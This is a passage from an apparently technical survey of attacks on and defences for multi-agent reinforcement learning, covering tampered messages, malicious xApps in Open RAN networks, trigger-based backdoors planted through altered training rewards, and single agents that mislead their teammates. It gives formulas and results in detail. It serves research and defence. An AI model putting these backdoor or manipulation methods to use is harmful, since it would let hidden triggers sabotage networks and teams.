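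Their formulas show how the usual loss can lead an attacker to choose the wrong victim. Suppose a car at a junction can stop or go. One agent estimates that the right action is worth 4.6 more in future reward than the wrong one, which the formulas convert into a probability of 0.99 for the right action. For a second agent, the difference is only 0.2 and the probability 0.55. With the usual loss, the gradient is proportional to the probability of the wrong action, which is 0.01 for the first agent and 0.45 for the second. If messages influence both agents equally, the attacker picks the second, whose mistake reduces estimated future reward by only 0.2. With the weighted loss, the gradient is proportional to the probability of the right action, so the attacker picks the first agent, whose mistake reduces estimated future reward by 4.6.

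The researchers tested the attacks on simulated teams in five environments: a navigation task, two versions of a predator-prey game, and two road networks where cars must avoid collisions. None involved sharing spectrum. The teams ranged from three learning agents in the navigation and predator-prey tasks to as many as 20 in the larger road network.

In that larger network, the average reward was −28.2 without an attack. When the attacker acted in about a quarter of the time steps and chose messages at random, the reward fell to −31.1 with the usual loss and −164.2 with weighted loss. Ranking the messages by their scores lowered the weighted-loss reward only slightly more, to −169.8. In this case, the choice of agent and moment seems to have mattered much more than the choice of message.

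The next table shows the average number of collisions per run in the same network, where agents shared their full observations. Without an attack, the average was 0.14. Under the older timing rule, the attacker acts when an agent's estimates for its best and worst actions differ most, and chooses messages at random.

| Share of time steps attacked | Weighted loss | Maximum loss | Older timing rule |
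|---|---|---|---|
| About 25% | 13.55 | 11.94 | 8.08 |
| About 50% | 17.29 | 18.03 | 15.23 |
| About 75% | 15.29 | 14.06 | 22.00 |

The new methods outperformed the older rule when the attacker could act only rarely, but the older rule did more damage at the highest attack rate. The new methods improved the attack in half of the 30 combinations of environment, communication method and attack rate.

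Some attacks helped the victims. In the navigation task, altering messages in a quarter of the steps raised the reward from 1.56 to about 2, so the agents' original choices can't have been the best available. This contradicts the attack's assumption that a well-trained agent can identify its worst action.

### Why short learned codes were harder to attack

Standen and colleagues repeated the tests with agents that had learned to communicate using only four short codes. The attacks did much less harm. In the large road network, there were at most 0.19 collisions per run under the new methods, compared with 0.16 without an attack and 0.67 under the most effective older rule.

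A receiver could probably reduce the effect further by rounding each message to the nearest valid code. Each code is a pair of numbers, both either 1 or −1, so any two codes are at least 2 apart. The attacker could move a message by at most 1, for example from (1, 1) to (0.4, 0.8), which rounding would restore to (1, 1). The experiment allowed these in-between values, but a digital link that carries only four codes would not. An attacker on such a link would have to replace one code with another, which is a larger change than the study permitted.

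However, short codes carry less information than full observations, and some tasks may need the missing detail. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (2025) instead reduces the team's dependence on any particular message. During training, an adversary learns which communication is most important and blocks it, so the agents must learn to work without it. The method aims to spread important information across more of the team, which would leave fewer weak links for an attacker to find.

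### Voting over subsets of messages

Neither of these measures has a guarantee against an attacker who can rewrite a message completely. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence that has such a guarantee if most of the messages are genuine, and it doesn't need to identify the false ones.

During training, the agent receives its own observations and a random subset of $k$ messages at each step. In operation, it applies the same policy to every possible subset of $k$ messages. It then chooses the most common resulting action if the actions are separate options, such as channels, or the median if they are continuous, such as speeds.

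Suppose an agent receives seven messages and uses subsets of two. There are

$$\binom{7}{2} = 21$$

subsets. If one message is false, the subsets without it come from the other six messages, so $\binom{6}{2} = 15$ are clean. If two are false, only $\binom{5}{2} = 10$ are clean.

For continuous actions, Sun and colleagues require more than half of the subsets to be clean. With $M$ messages, of which $C$ are false, the condition is

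$$\binom{M-C}{k} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{M}{k}.$$

The condition holds with one false message, because 15 clean subsets exceed the threshold of 10.5, but it fails with two, which leave only 10. When the condition holds, the median must lie within the range of actions computed from the clean subsets, whatever the false messages contain.

That range is not always safe. If some clean subsets suggest 40 mph and others 50, then 45 is probably a reasonable speed. But if some suggest steering left around an obstacle and others right, the median could be straight ahead. The guarantee is therefore most useful when honest messages lead to similar actions.

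A majority of clean subsets is not enough when the actions are separate options. With one false message, the 15 clean subsets might split evenly among three channels, five votes each, and the attacker could make a fourth channel win by giving it the other six votes. Sun and colleagues therefore require the winner to have more votes than there are contaminated subsets. In this example it needs at least seven, so at least one clean subset must have chosen it.

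With two false messages, 11 subsets are contaminated and 10 are clean. The guarantee requires at least 12 votes for the winning action, so an attacker who controls all the contaminated votes can prevent the guarantee from applying. A less capable attacker may fail to change some of those votes, and if 12 subsets still agree on an action, the guarantee holds.

### The cost in lost information

Smaller subsets make the vote more robust. With subsets of one message, five of the seven are clean when two messages are false and four are clean when three are false, a majority in both cases. But the policy then never processes two messages together.

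Voting over subsets of messages works best when the messages overlap, so that leaving most of them out changes little. If each of seven neighbours reports on a different channel, an agent that uses all the messages can compare all seven channels. With subsets of two, each vote is based on only two channels, and the policy never sees all seven reports at once. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, larger subsets gave better results when there was no attack but less protection against attacks.

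The defence also takes more computation. With nine messages and subsets of two, the agent must run its policy 36 times per decision. It can use a random sample of the subsets instead, but the guarantee then holds only with a certain probability.

Sun and colleagues tested the defence on two simulated teams of learners that shared a policy: nine agents that collected food, and ten distributors that managed stocks of three products. The attacker altered messages to one victim, and in the hardest test it learned to reduce that victim's reward. Ordinary agents sometimes did worse under attack than an agent that received no messages. Adversarial training did not clearly help, because the false messages could differ from the true ones by any amount.

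Agents using the voting defence with subsets of two earned about the same reward with one or two false messages as with none. With three false messages, which is more than the guarantee covers, they still did better than agents without the defence.

A jammer could weaken this protection just by blocking honest messages. Suppose an agent in the food-collecting team receives eight messages, two of them false. Then 15 of the 28 two-message subsets are clean, which is just enough for continuous actions. If the jammer blocks one honest message, only 10 of the remaining 21 subsets are clean, which is too few. Sun and colleagues suggest training policies for several subset sizes, which would let the agent switch to single messages, where five of seven are clean. However, it would have to switch without knowing how many of the remaining messages were false.

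## Learned control programs in open mobile networks

The radio access network consists of the base stations that connect phones to a mobile network and the equipment that runs those stations. Open RAN, a design developed by the industry's O-RAN Alliance, divides this network into parts with published interfaces, so an operator can combine hardware and software from different companies. Outside companies can also write the programs that control the radios, so an attacker may be able to reach a learned controller without a transmitter.

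Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, describe how these programs work. Base stations send measurements to a computer called the near-real-time controller, which stores them in a database. The measurements include data rates, signal quality and the block error rate (the share of data blocks that arrive damaged). Programs called xApps read the latest values and decide, for example, how fast a phone should transmit. The controller passes each decision back to the base station. The loop takes between 10 milliseconds and one second. Another controller handles slower decisions, using programs called rApps.

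xApps can read, write and modify data in the database through a common software interface. One vendor's xApp can therefore change the measurements that another vendor's xApp relies on.

### How several xApps become a multi-agent system

Developers have proposed reinforcement learning for many of these tasks, including moving phones between cells and dividing capacity among services. Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* that independently developed xApps and rApps may act on the same network resources. Their actions can conflict, and each program then learns in an environment that the others keep changing.

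Two xApps can create a harmful cycle even when each does what its vendor intended. For example, one xApp might move phones to the least busy cell while another saves energy by lowering the power of idle cells. If the second xApp turns down an idle cell just as the first sends it 20 phones, those phones get weak signals. The first xApp then moves them away, leaving the cell idle again, and the cycle repeats.

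In most of the cooperative systems described so far, one developer trained all the agents together and could give them a common reward. Competing vendors might do neither. In that case, their xApps form a general Markov game, with a separate reward for each agent, even though nobody designed them as a multi-agent system. An attacker could also exploit this arrangement. According to Chiejina and colleagues, the O-RAN Alliance's security group lists as threats xApps that deliberately contradict the decisions of other xApps and xApps that use up shared computing resources.

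### Antenna tilt and deployment status

Some MARL designs for mobile networks have a single developer. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Common Policy for Antenna Tilt Optimization* (Mendo, Outes-Carnero and colleagues, 2023) describes a system from the equipment maker Ericsson that adjusts the angle of each cell's antenna. Changing the angle can improve the signal in one cell and cause interference in the next.

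Each cell has its own agent, and all the agents share one policy network. An agent observes its antenna's settings, the coverage and congestion in its cell, and the congestion in nearby cells. At each step it tilts the antenna up or down by one degree or leaves it alone. Its reward is

$$R_{t+1} = 1000 \cdot \frac{M_{t+1} - M_t}{M_t}, \qquad M = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(G + G^{\text{neigh}} - C - C^{\text{neigh}}\right),$$

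where $G$ is the share of traffic with good coverage and quality, $C$ is the congestion rate, and the other two terms are weighted averages for neighbouring cells.

The researchers trained the agents in simulation and then applied them to a test network, which was also simulated. The agents adjusted 183 of its 273 cells. Over 20 steps, the share of good traffic rose by 31.6 per cent on average, compared with 16.3 per cent for a system of expert rules and 27.6 per cent for agents without data from their neighbours. Agents that kept learning on the test network reached 34.0 per cent after 14 steps, but then fell to 32.4 per cent. The researchers think that small oscillations around the best angles distorted the training.

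Mendo and colleagues did not test an attack, but their reward formula suggests how the effect of a false measurement could spread. Suppose $G$ and $G^{\text{neigh}}$ are 0.60 and both congestion rates are 0.10, so $M = 1.5$. A good change of angle raises $G$ to 0.65 and $M$ to 1.525, which earns a reward of 16.7. If a neighbouring cell falsely reports enough congestion to raise $C^{\text{neigh}}$ to 0.20, $M$ instead falls to 1.475 and the reward becomes −16.7. Agents still in training would treat the good change as a mistake, and the shared network would spread this error to every cell.

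This work is therefore evidence that a MARL design was developed, but not that it was deployed in the field, and its agents are not xApps. It is unclear how widely operators use learned xApps in commercial networks. The attack experiments below used laboratory equipment, recorded data or simulators.

### A malicious xApp that alters measurements

Sapavath, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN*, connected a laboratory controller to a simulated 5G network. They attacked an xApp that classified the type of interference from an image of the radio signal. A malicious xApp with full knowledge of this classifier used FGSM or PGD to alter the images in the database. On simulated signals, the classifier was 99.9 per cent accurate without an attack, and PGD with a budget of 0.04 reduced its accuracy to zero. The base station then applied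 the wrong remedy, such as switching to a slower transmission scheme when it should have changed frequency, and the network's capacity fell.

Chiejina and colleagues repeated the attack over the air, using a laboratory base station, one user device and a jammer. The xApp they attacked had to detect the jammer. The base station used the highest transmission rate if the xApp found no jammer, and otherwise adapted the rate to the conditions. The malicious xApp tried to make jammed signals look clean, so that the device would transmit too fast and many blocks would arrive damaged.

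One version of the victim took images of the signal as input, and the other took four measurements: signal quality, data rate, block error rate and transmission scheme. The table gives the accuracy of both versions, in per cent, with an attack budget of 0.1.

| Victim's input | No attack | Attack | Attack, after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal images | 98 | 0 | 96 |
| Network measurements | 97.9 | 3.7 | 98.3 |

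Both studies tested attacks on classifiers trained on labelled examples. The experiments confirm that an attack can be made through the database, but they do not measure its effect on a reinforcement learner or on several xApps that read the same false data.

On the testbed, FGSM reduced the network's performance slightly more than PGD, which is usually the stronger attack. Chiejina and colleagues attribute this to speed, because the malicious xApp has to overwrite the newest data before the victim reads them, and PGD takes longer to compute. A faster controller therefore leaves the attacker less time. The complete loop took 546 milliseconds with images and 56 milliseconds with measurements.

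Their defence, distillation, trains one network and then uses its output probabilities to train a second network of the same design. The probabilities come from the formula

$$P_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $z_i$ is the network's score for class $i$. A high "temperature" $T$ makes the probabilities more even. With scores of 4 and 0, for example, the first class has a probability of 0.98 at $T = 1$ but only 0.55 at $T = 20$. The second network learns from these softer values as well as from the correct labels, which should make it less sensitive to small changes in its input.

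Distillation worked better than adversarial training, although the adversarial training used a perturbation budget of only 0.02 and the test used budgets up to 0.1. It is unclear from the paper whether the malicious xApp recomputed its changes for the distilled network, as an attacker with full knowledge could. The researchers left several stronger attacks to future work. An operator could address the cause more directly by allowing xApps to read measurements but not overwrite them, though neither study tested this restriction.

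### How a seller plants a backdoor

Training a good policy is expensive, so an operator may buy one. *ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) considers a malicious vendor that sells an xApp with a backdoor. The operator cannot inspect or retrain the xApp, and under ordinary conditions it performs as well as one without a backdoor.

The vendor plants the backdoor by changing the rewards during training. Suppose an xApp can either maintain the quality of service or degrade it. TrojDRL, one of four methods in the study, shows the learner a trigger in about half of the training runs and uses the reward

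$$R = \begin{cases} \Delta\text{QoS} + b & \text{if the trigger is present and the agent degrades service},\\ \Delta\text{QoS} - b & \text{if the trigger is present and the agent maintains service},\\ \Delta\text{QoS} - c & \text{if there is no trigger and the agent degrades service},\\ \Delta\text{QoS} & \text{if there is no trigger and the agent maintains service}. \end{cases}$$

Here $\Delta\text{QoS}$ is the change in quality of service, $b$ is a bonus and $c$ is a penalty. If $b = 1$, $c = 0.1$ and quality does not change, degrading service gives a reward of 1 with the trigger and −0.1 without it. The best policy therefore behaves well until the trigger appears. Ordinary reward poisoning makes a policy worse all the time, whereas a well-trained backdoor does not show up in tests without the trigger.

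The other methods differ in how they corrupt training. SleeperNets changes the stored rewards after a training run and shows the trigger during only one stretch of that run. BadRL poisons only the steps where the harmful action would do the most damage, which reduces the effort needed. Q-Incept puts forged experience into the memory the agent learns from. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) also mentions a 2025 attack that plants a backdoor by editing the parameters of a finished policy, so even an honest vendor's product could be compromised before it reaches the operator.

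The attacker must alter the live measurements to activate the backdoor in Uddin and colleagues' study. A malicious xApp with write access to the database could do that, so an attacker could combine the two kinds of attack. According to Uddin and colleagues, a 2025 study by Lacava and colleagues demonstrated practical backdoors on a real Open RAN testbed.

### A trigger made of ordinary actions

An attacker doesn't always need access to the victim's data. In BackdooRL, a 2021 attack on two-player competitive games, the trigger is a particular sequence of moves by the opponent. Chen and colleagues explain that the attacker trains a single network to imitate two kinds of recorded play, one in which the player tries to win and one in which it fails as fast as possible. The network learns to switch from winning to failing after the opponent performs the trigger sequence.

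Chen and colleagues rebuilt this attack in a simulated contest between two human-like robots that run towards opposite goals. Under attack, the infected player won 34.7 per cent of its contests, compared with 47.0 per cent for a clean player. The victim was a single learner, not a team.

### One infected agent in a cooperative team

Early backdoors for cooperative MARL infected every agent. In *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Yan and Liu (2024) infected only one member of a simulated StarCraft team. The trigger is a short movement by an enemy unit that the attacker controls. Over five time steps, the unit moves west, east, west and east again at set distances from the infected agent. No single observation contains the whole trigger, but the agent's network has memory, so it can recognize the sequence.

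To plant the backdoor, the attacker takes a trained team, freezes the other agents and retrains one. For a fixed period after the trigger, its reward combines two parts. The first turns the team's reward upside down:

$$r^e = R_{\max} + R_{\min} - R.$$

If rewards range from 0 to 20, an action that would normally earn 18 now earns 2. The second part counts how many teammates change their next action because of the infected agent's action. To calculate this number, the attacker runs a time step with the agent's normal action, rewinds the simulator, and runs the step again with the harmful action. The attack succeeded 91.6 per cent of the time, and performance without the trigger changed by 3.7 per cent.

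*BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) developed this attack further by replacing the reversed reward with one that grows as teammates approach a situation in which the team had previously done very badly. In most of the StarCraft tests, only 5 per cent of the retraining games contained the trigger. The table shows the percentage of games won by teams trained with three algorithms. VDN and QMIX combine the agents' separate estimates of future reward into one for the team.

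| Team size | Algorithm | Clean team | Infected, no trigger | Infected, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | VDN | 95.6 | 93.7 | 3.1 |
| 8 | MAPPO | 97.5 | 91.6 | 18.4 |
| 5 | QMIX | 95.9 | 92.8 | 1.9 |
| 5 | MAPPO | 97.9 | 90.8 | 16.7 |
| 3 | VDN | 97.4 | 95.5 | 0 |
| 3 | MAPPO | 97.5 | 94.1 | 13.2 |

When one of three units stops fighting, the team loses a third of its strength, so a defeat is weak evidence that the infected unit influenced the others. The eight-unit team gives better evidence. After the trigger, the infected unit left the battle but stayed within sight of its teammates. Some of them followed it into bad positions, and the team stopped concentrating its fire on one enemy at a time.

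Fang and colleagues found a similar effect in a pursuit game, where eight agents must surround ten evaders. In the run they examined, every clean agent received less reward during the attack. Most did not recover immediately afterward, because the infected agent had drawn some of them out of position.

Without the trigger, the infected MAPPO teams' win rates were about 3 to 7 percentage points lower than those of the clean teams. A few hundred test games could reveal the larger differences, but a buyer may have no clean version for comparison. Two detectors designed for ordinary neural networks, which look for poisoned samples that produce unusual activity inside the network, could not separate 950 poisoned samples from 28,000 clean ones.

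To prepare the attack, the attacker still needs copies of the other agents' policies and a simulator that can return to an earlier state. The method also assumes that one agent can have a different policy from the rest. With parameter sharing, as in the antenna-tilt design, every agent would carry the backdoor, but only those that observed the trigger would act on it.

An attacker might adapt this kind of trigger to a mobile network by switching a phone's traffic on and off in a set pattern. The measurements would be genuine, so restricting write access to the database would not help. None of these studies tested such a trigger.

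### A backdoor divided among several policies

Attackers can also exploit agents that learn from one another's policies. *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) describes an attack that splits a backdoor among several malicious agents. Each malicious agent hides one part in the policy it shares, and each part covers different states of the environment. An honest agent that learns from all these policies assembles the complete backdoor in its own policy.

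Suppose the full backdoor makes an xApp degrade service at low, medium and high traffic levels whenever the trigger appears. Three malicious participants could each supply a policy that misbehaves at only one of these levels. An inspector who examined one policy would find at most a third of the harmful behaviour, and might miss it if the tests did not cover that level. The researchers tested the attack in simulated Atari games, not in a mobile network.

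### Removing the trigger from the measurements

ORAN-DEFEND, the defence by Uddin and colleagues, filters the suspect policy's observations and leaves the policy itself unchanged. Network measurements tend to move together. For example, when the signal weakens, the data rate usually falls and errors rise. The defence finds the main patterns in recorded clean data, then removes anything that does not fit them from each observation before the policy receives it.

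If two measurements are scaled so that they are always equal in normal operation, a clean observation might be (1, 1). A trigger that adds (0.5, −0.5) would change it to (1.5, 0.5). The filter moves this to the closest point with equal values, (1, 1), which removes the trigger completely. But a trigger that adds (−2, −2) would produce (−1, −1), which also fits the normal pattern, so the filter leaves it unchanged.

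The full method does the same with 160 numbers, consisting of eight measurements over 20 time steps. If $\hat\mu$ is the average clean observation and the columns of $U$ are the 20 main patterns, the filtered observation is

$$\hat s = \hat\mu + U U^{\top}(s - \hat\mu).$$

The experiment used one learner with two possible actions and data recorded from Colosseum, a large radio-network emulator. When the researchers confined the triggers to changes outside the normal patterns, the filter restored all the reward lost under each of the four attacks, as the algebra predicts. In the harder test, the attacker could alter the measurements freely. The second column of the next table gives the size of the part of the trigger outside the normal patterns, as a percentage of the whole trigger's size. The last two columns give the percentage of lost reward that each defence restored.

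| Backdoor | Outside normal patterns | Restored by the filter | Restored by an autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SleeperNets | 67.4 | 22.1 | 94.7 |
| Q-Incept | 45.2 | 0.1 | 96.0 |
| TrojDRL | 36.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

The autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reconstruct clean observations. Unlike the filter, it can represent nonlinear relationships between measurements, which probably explains its better results. However, these triggers were not designed to evade it.

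The filter also depends on clean calibration data. When attacked observations made up 10 per cent of the data used to find the normal patterns, its recovery against BadRL fell from 99.9 per cent to zero.

The lost reward is a poor measure of harm to phone users, because most of it came from a fixed penalty for choosing the harmful action. Total reward under attack was −4.91 with a penalty of 0.12 per step, but only −0.16 with no penalty. The results are a better measure of how often the defence stopped the policy from choosing that action. Uddin and colleagues did not run the defence on a live controller.

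### Searching for the trigger before an attacker uses it

Plan2Cleanse, by Chen and colleagues, can find triggers that consist of several actions. It needs a simulator and the ability to run the suspect policy, but no access to its parameters. The method searches for actions by an opponent that make the policy perform badly. It scores a sequence by the reward the policy loses,

$$Q(a_1, \dots, a_T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}(-r_t)\right],$$

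and spends more of its search on continuations of the most harmful sequences. If actions can take any value in a range, it alternates between random choices and choices close to the most harmful action found so far.

The researchers tested the method on an infected controller in a simulated mobile network and on two-player contests between robots. They compared it with PolicyCleanse, an earlier method that trains another agent to look for the trigger. The table shows the percentage of searches that found a working trigger.

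| Infected policy | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile network, backdoor responds almost always | 1.3 | 94.9 | 93.6 |
| Mobile network, backdoor responds sometimes | 2.0 | 48.4 | 90.6 |
| Mobile network, backdoor responds rarely | 1.5 | 12.1 | 73.5 |
| Human-like robots | 3.0 | 60.9 | 99.7 |
| Four-legged robots | 58.6 | 59.5 | 94.6 |

Plan2Cleanse found no triggers in clean policies. Its advantage was greatest when the backdoor rarely responded, but about a quarter of its searches in those cases still failed. Random search did nearly as well as PolicyCleanse against the four-legged robots, perhaps because their limited range of movement made it easy to trigger the backdoor by accident.

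Once the operator knows a trigger, Plan2Cleanse can also intervene during operation. If an opponent's action is close to part of a known trigger, it simulates alternatives to the policy's next action and picks the one with the highest expected reward. In the mobile network, this kept the average data rate above 11.5 gigabytes per second in the two harder cases, compared with 12.1 for a clean controller. Each intervention took about 26 milliseconds on a desktop computer with a graphics card, which is fast enough for much of the near-real-time range but not for a 10-millisecond loop.

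Plan2Cleanse raised the infected human-like robot's win rate from 34.7 to 53.3 per cent, above the clean robot's 47.0 per cent. The planner may have improved the robot's play in general as well as countering the backdoor. PolicyCleanse did better with the four-legged robots, reaching a win rate of 40.3 per cent compared with 31.3 per cent for Plan2Cleanse.

### Would these defences protect a team?

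Uddin and colleagues' experiment used a single agent and previously recorded data. Chen and colleagues' main experiments included opponents but no team of cooperating learners. Neither defence was therefore tested against an attack like BLAST in these experiments.

Several learned xApps would make ORAN-DEFEND's task harder. If one vendor updates its program, the normal patterns in the shared measurements may change. The filter could then remove genuine information from the inputs of every other xApp that uses the filter, until the operator collected new clean data. The filter also would not counter an infected teammate's ordinary actions, because the clean agents would observe them accurately.

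Plan2Cleanse seems easier to adapt, since it could search for enemy movements that reduce the whole team's reward. To predict how one agent's failure would spread, its simulator would have to run all the other agents too. An operator might be able to do this even with sealed xApps from competing vendors, because the search needs only their decisions. But the operator would have to repeat the search whenever a vendor changed an xApp, and a backdoor might respond only to a particular combination of xApps.

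## Attacks that exploit cooperation between agents

A backdoor such as BLAST spreads harm from one infected agent to its teammates, but the attacker has to tamper with training first. Attackers can also exploit cooperation between agents without tampering with their training.

One reason is that changing several agents' actions together can do more harm than the separate changes would suggest. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define this extra harm using a critic that estimates future safety cost, a measure of unsafe behaviour. Let $\Delta_i$ be the rise in estimated cost when only agent $i$ changes its action, and $\Delta_{\text{joint}}$ the rise when all the attacked agents change theirs. The extra harm is

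$$\Delta_{\text{joint}} - \sum_i \Delta_i.$$

Suppose two drones fly side by side. If only one drifts towards the other, the gap narrows and this does 1 unit of harm. If both drift inwards, they almost collide and this does 10 units of harm, 8 more than the total from the two drifts separately. If both drift to the left, the gap doesn't change and the total harm may be less than 2 units. An attacker who plans for the whole team can look for the harmful combinations.

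All the victims described below were teams of several learners, and almost all the tests ran in simulation.

### One agent that misleads its teammates

*Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker that controls a single team member. In practice, an attacker might hijack a robot or join a shared computing system as an ordinary worker. The attacker in the paper can't alter the other agents' observations, read their neural networks or choose which member it controls. It can influence its teammates only through its actions, which they observe and respond to.

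The attack (AMI) is black-box, but the attacker first trains in a simulator against the victims' fixed policies, with access to the full state. It therefore needs to be able to run a copy of the victims' team, or a team that behaves similarly. During the attack, it uses only its own observations.

The attacker's basic reward rises when the team does badly. Li and colleagues added a bonus for influencing teammates, based on a neural network that predicts each teammate's next action. One way to measure influence is mutual information,

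$$I = H(\text{teammate's action}) - H(\text{teammate's action} \mid \text{attacker's action}),$$

where $H$ is uncertainty in bits. Both terms also take the current state and the teammates' current actions as given.

This measure can reward an attacker who has no influence. Suppose a teammate moves north or east equally often, whatever the attacker does. If the attacker learns to predict these moves and always turns left before a move north and right before a move east, its action reveals the teammate's next one. The mutual information is then 1 − 0 = 1 bit, although the attacker has changed nothing. Li and colleagues therefore dropped the second term. The first term is 1 bit whether or not the attacker predicts the teammate's moves, so predicting them no longer increases its reward.

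They then replaced general unpredictability with a specific target. A second learner, used only during training, picks an action that each teammate should be led to take, and learns by trial and error which targets hurt the team most. For tasks with separate action options, the attacker's full reward is

$$r = r^{\alpha} - \lambda \sum_i \lVert p_i - e_i \rVert_1,$$

where $r^{\alpha}$ is the basic reward and $\lambda$ is a weight. The list $p_i$ contains the predicted probabilities of teammate $i$'s next actions, and $e_i$ has a 1 for the target action and 0 for the rest. If the attacker raises the probability of the target from 0.3 to 0.8, the distance falls from 1.4 to 0.4. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the reward rises by 0.1.

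The victims were MAPPO teams in six StarCraft battles and six tasks where agents control the joints of a simulated robot. In 10 of the 12 tasks, AMI did more harm than four earlier attacks adapted to control the same agent. Restoring the second term of the mutual information made the attack on one simulated running robot weaker than an ordinary adversarial policy with no influence bonus.

In a battle of ten units against eleven, the attacker's movements split its team into two groups. One group met the enemy while the other was still on its way, and the units fired at different enemies instead of destroying them one by one. The attacker also walked into enemy fire. As with BLAST, the loss of a unit could explain part of the defeat, so a comparison with other attackers that controlled the same unit is better evidence that the attacker influenced its teammates.

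### A test on ten physical robots

Li and colleagues also tested AMI on ten small e-puck2 robots that had to gather in one place from scattered positions in an indoor arena. The researchers trained the team and the attacker in simulation, then installed the fixed policies on the robots. The attacker controlled one robot.

Each attack was run ten times and scored by the distances between the robots. AMI scored 5.43 higher on average than the best of the other attacks, a statistically significant difference. However, the score includes the attacker's distance from the other robots, so the attacker can also raise it by just driving away.

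The robots' behaviour is more informative. Under the other attacks, the attacker drove off and the victims gathered as usual, but under AMI one victim left the group and joined the attacker. This shows an attack learned in simulation can influence a physical team, although the effect was modest, the task was simple, and the robots had no defence.

### Attacking the agents that come to help

When one agent in a team gets into trouble, others may change their plans to help it. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack that targets these helpers.

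Wolfpack requires far more access than AMI. The attacker can replace the agents' actions, and it knows the full state and the team's value function $Q^{\text{tot}}$, which estimates future reward from everyone's actions. It begins with one randomly chosen agent and replaces that agent's action with

$$\tilde a^i = \arg\min_{a}\, Q^{\text{tot}}(s, a, a^{-i}),$$

the action that most reduces the team's expected reward while the others keep theirs. For the next three time steps, it does the same to a group of likely helpers.

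To choose the helpers, the attacker simulates one small training update in which the team learns from the loss in $Q^{\text{tot}}$. It converts each remaining agent's own value estimates before and after the update into action probabilities, then picks the agents whose probabilities change most.

Suppose the update changes a medic's probabilities of healing and retreating from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1, and the probabilities of a distant soldier's two actions from 0.5 each to 0.55 and 0.45. Lee and colleagues measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0.51 for the medic and 0.005 for the soldier. The attacker therefore predicts that the medic will help and targets it without waiting to see it do so.

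For each of the next 20 time steps, another neural network predicts how much reward the team would lose if the attack began then. The attacker chooses when to start partly at random, favouring the steps with the largest predicted losses.

In six StarCraft battles, Wolfpack reduced the average win rate of teams trained with QMIX from 98.7 per cent to 39.4 per cent. An earlier method, which evolves a varied set of attackers that each target one agent at a time, reduced it only to 69.6 per cent.

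In the comparison, every attack had the same number of time steps, but some could alter more actions than others. In the battle with eight units on each side, Wolfpack targets three helpers, so one attack can replace 10 actions in four steps (one in the first step and three in each of the next three). An attacker that targets one agent at a time can replace only four. Part of Wolfpack's advantage may therefore come from altering more actions.

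Lee and colleagues also tested versions of Wolfpack that chose the same number of helpers at random or by their distance from the first victim. Both did less harm in the two battles examined, which suggests that the choice of helpers matters too. Wolfpack wasn't always the stronger attack, however. In a three-against-three battle between units of different types, the attacked team won 84.4 per cent of the time under Wolfpack and 72.4 per cent under the evolved attackers.

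### Breaking safety limits while the reward stays normal

AMI and Wolfpack make a team fail at its task, which an operator would probably notice. Zhu and colleagues examined a less obvious failure in safe MARL, where agents maximize their reward while keeping each agent's expected safety cost below a limit. For example, cars at a junction might receive a reward for crossing quickly and a cost for coming too close to one another.

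The MinMax attack changes the observations of a few randomly chosen agents, altering each entry by at most $\epsilon$. The attacker knows the full state and has white-box access to the policies and critics. The attack aims to raise the safety cost without lowering the average reward.

The other agents may compensate. If a car moves too far into a junction, another can brake. Zhu and colleagues therefore choose the harmful actions by solving

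$$a_{\mathcal M}^{*} = \arg\max_{a_{\mathcal M}}\ \min_{\nu}\ Q\big(s,\ a_{\mathcal M},\ a_{\mathcal U} + \nu\big), \qquad \lVert \nu^j \rVert_2 \le \alpha \sigma^j.$$

Here $a_{\mathcal M}$ contains the attacked agents' actions and $a_{\mathcal U}$ contains the unaffected agents' normal actions. The compensating response is $\nu$, and its size for agent $j$ depends on a constant $\alpha$ and on $\sigma^j$, which measures how much that agent's actions normally vary. In the MinMax-C version, $Q$ is the critic's estimate of safety cost.

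A small example with invented costs shows why the minimum matters.

| Attacked car | Other car continues | Other car brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds through | 10 | 2 |
| Stops in the middle | 6 | 5 |

MinMax chooses to make the attacked car stop in the middle, because the cost is then at least 5 whatever the other car does. An attacker who ignored compensation would make the car speed through for a possible cost of 10, but the other car can reduce that to 2 by braking. MinMax then uses PGD to find a small change in the attacked car's observation that makes its policy stop in the middle.

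The unaffected agents may compensate for the attacked ones to keep the team within its safety limit. If the team is exactly at the limit and the attacked agents' actions raise the cost by 0.3, the others must lower it by 0.3. Zhu and colleagues proved that such a response exists for small changes, provided that the unaffected agents' actions can influence the cost. The proof does not guarantee that a trained policy will find the response in time. In a simulated junction, their predictions matched the other cars' next changes of action better than predictions that left out compensation.

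### Safety costs in a robot-hand task

The researchers tested MinMax on a simulated running robot, cars at a junction without traffic lights, and a pair of robot hands. In the last task, six agents control parts of the hands to turn two objects. Each time step in which one particular finger moves outside its permitted range adds 1 to the safety cost. The table gives the average cost per run with $\epsilon = 0.06$, for teams trained with four safe MARL algorithms.

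| Victims' algorithm | No attack | Random noise, 3 agents | MinMax-C, 1 agent | MinMax-C, 2 agents | MinMax-C, 3 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
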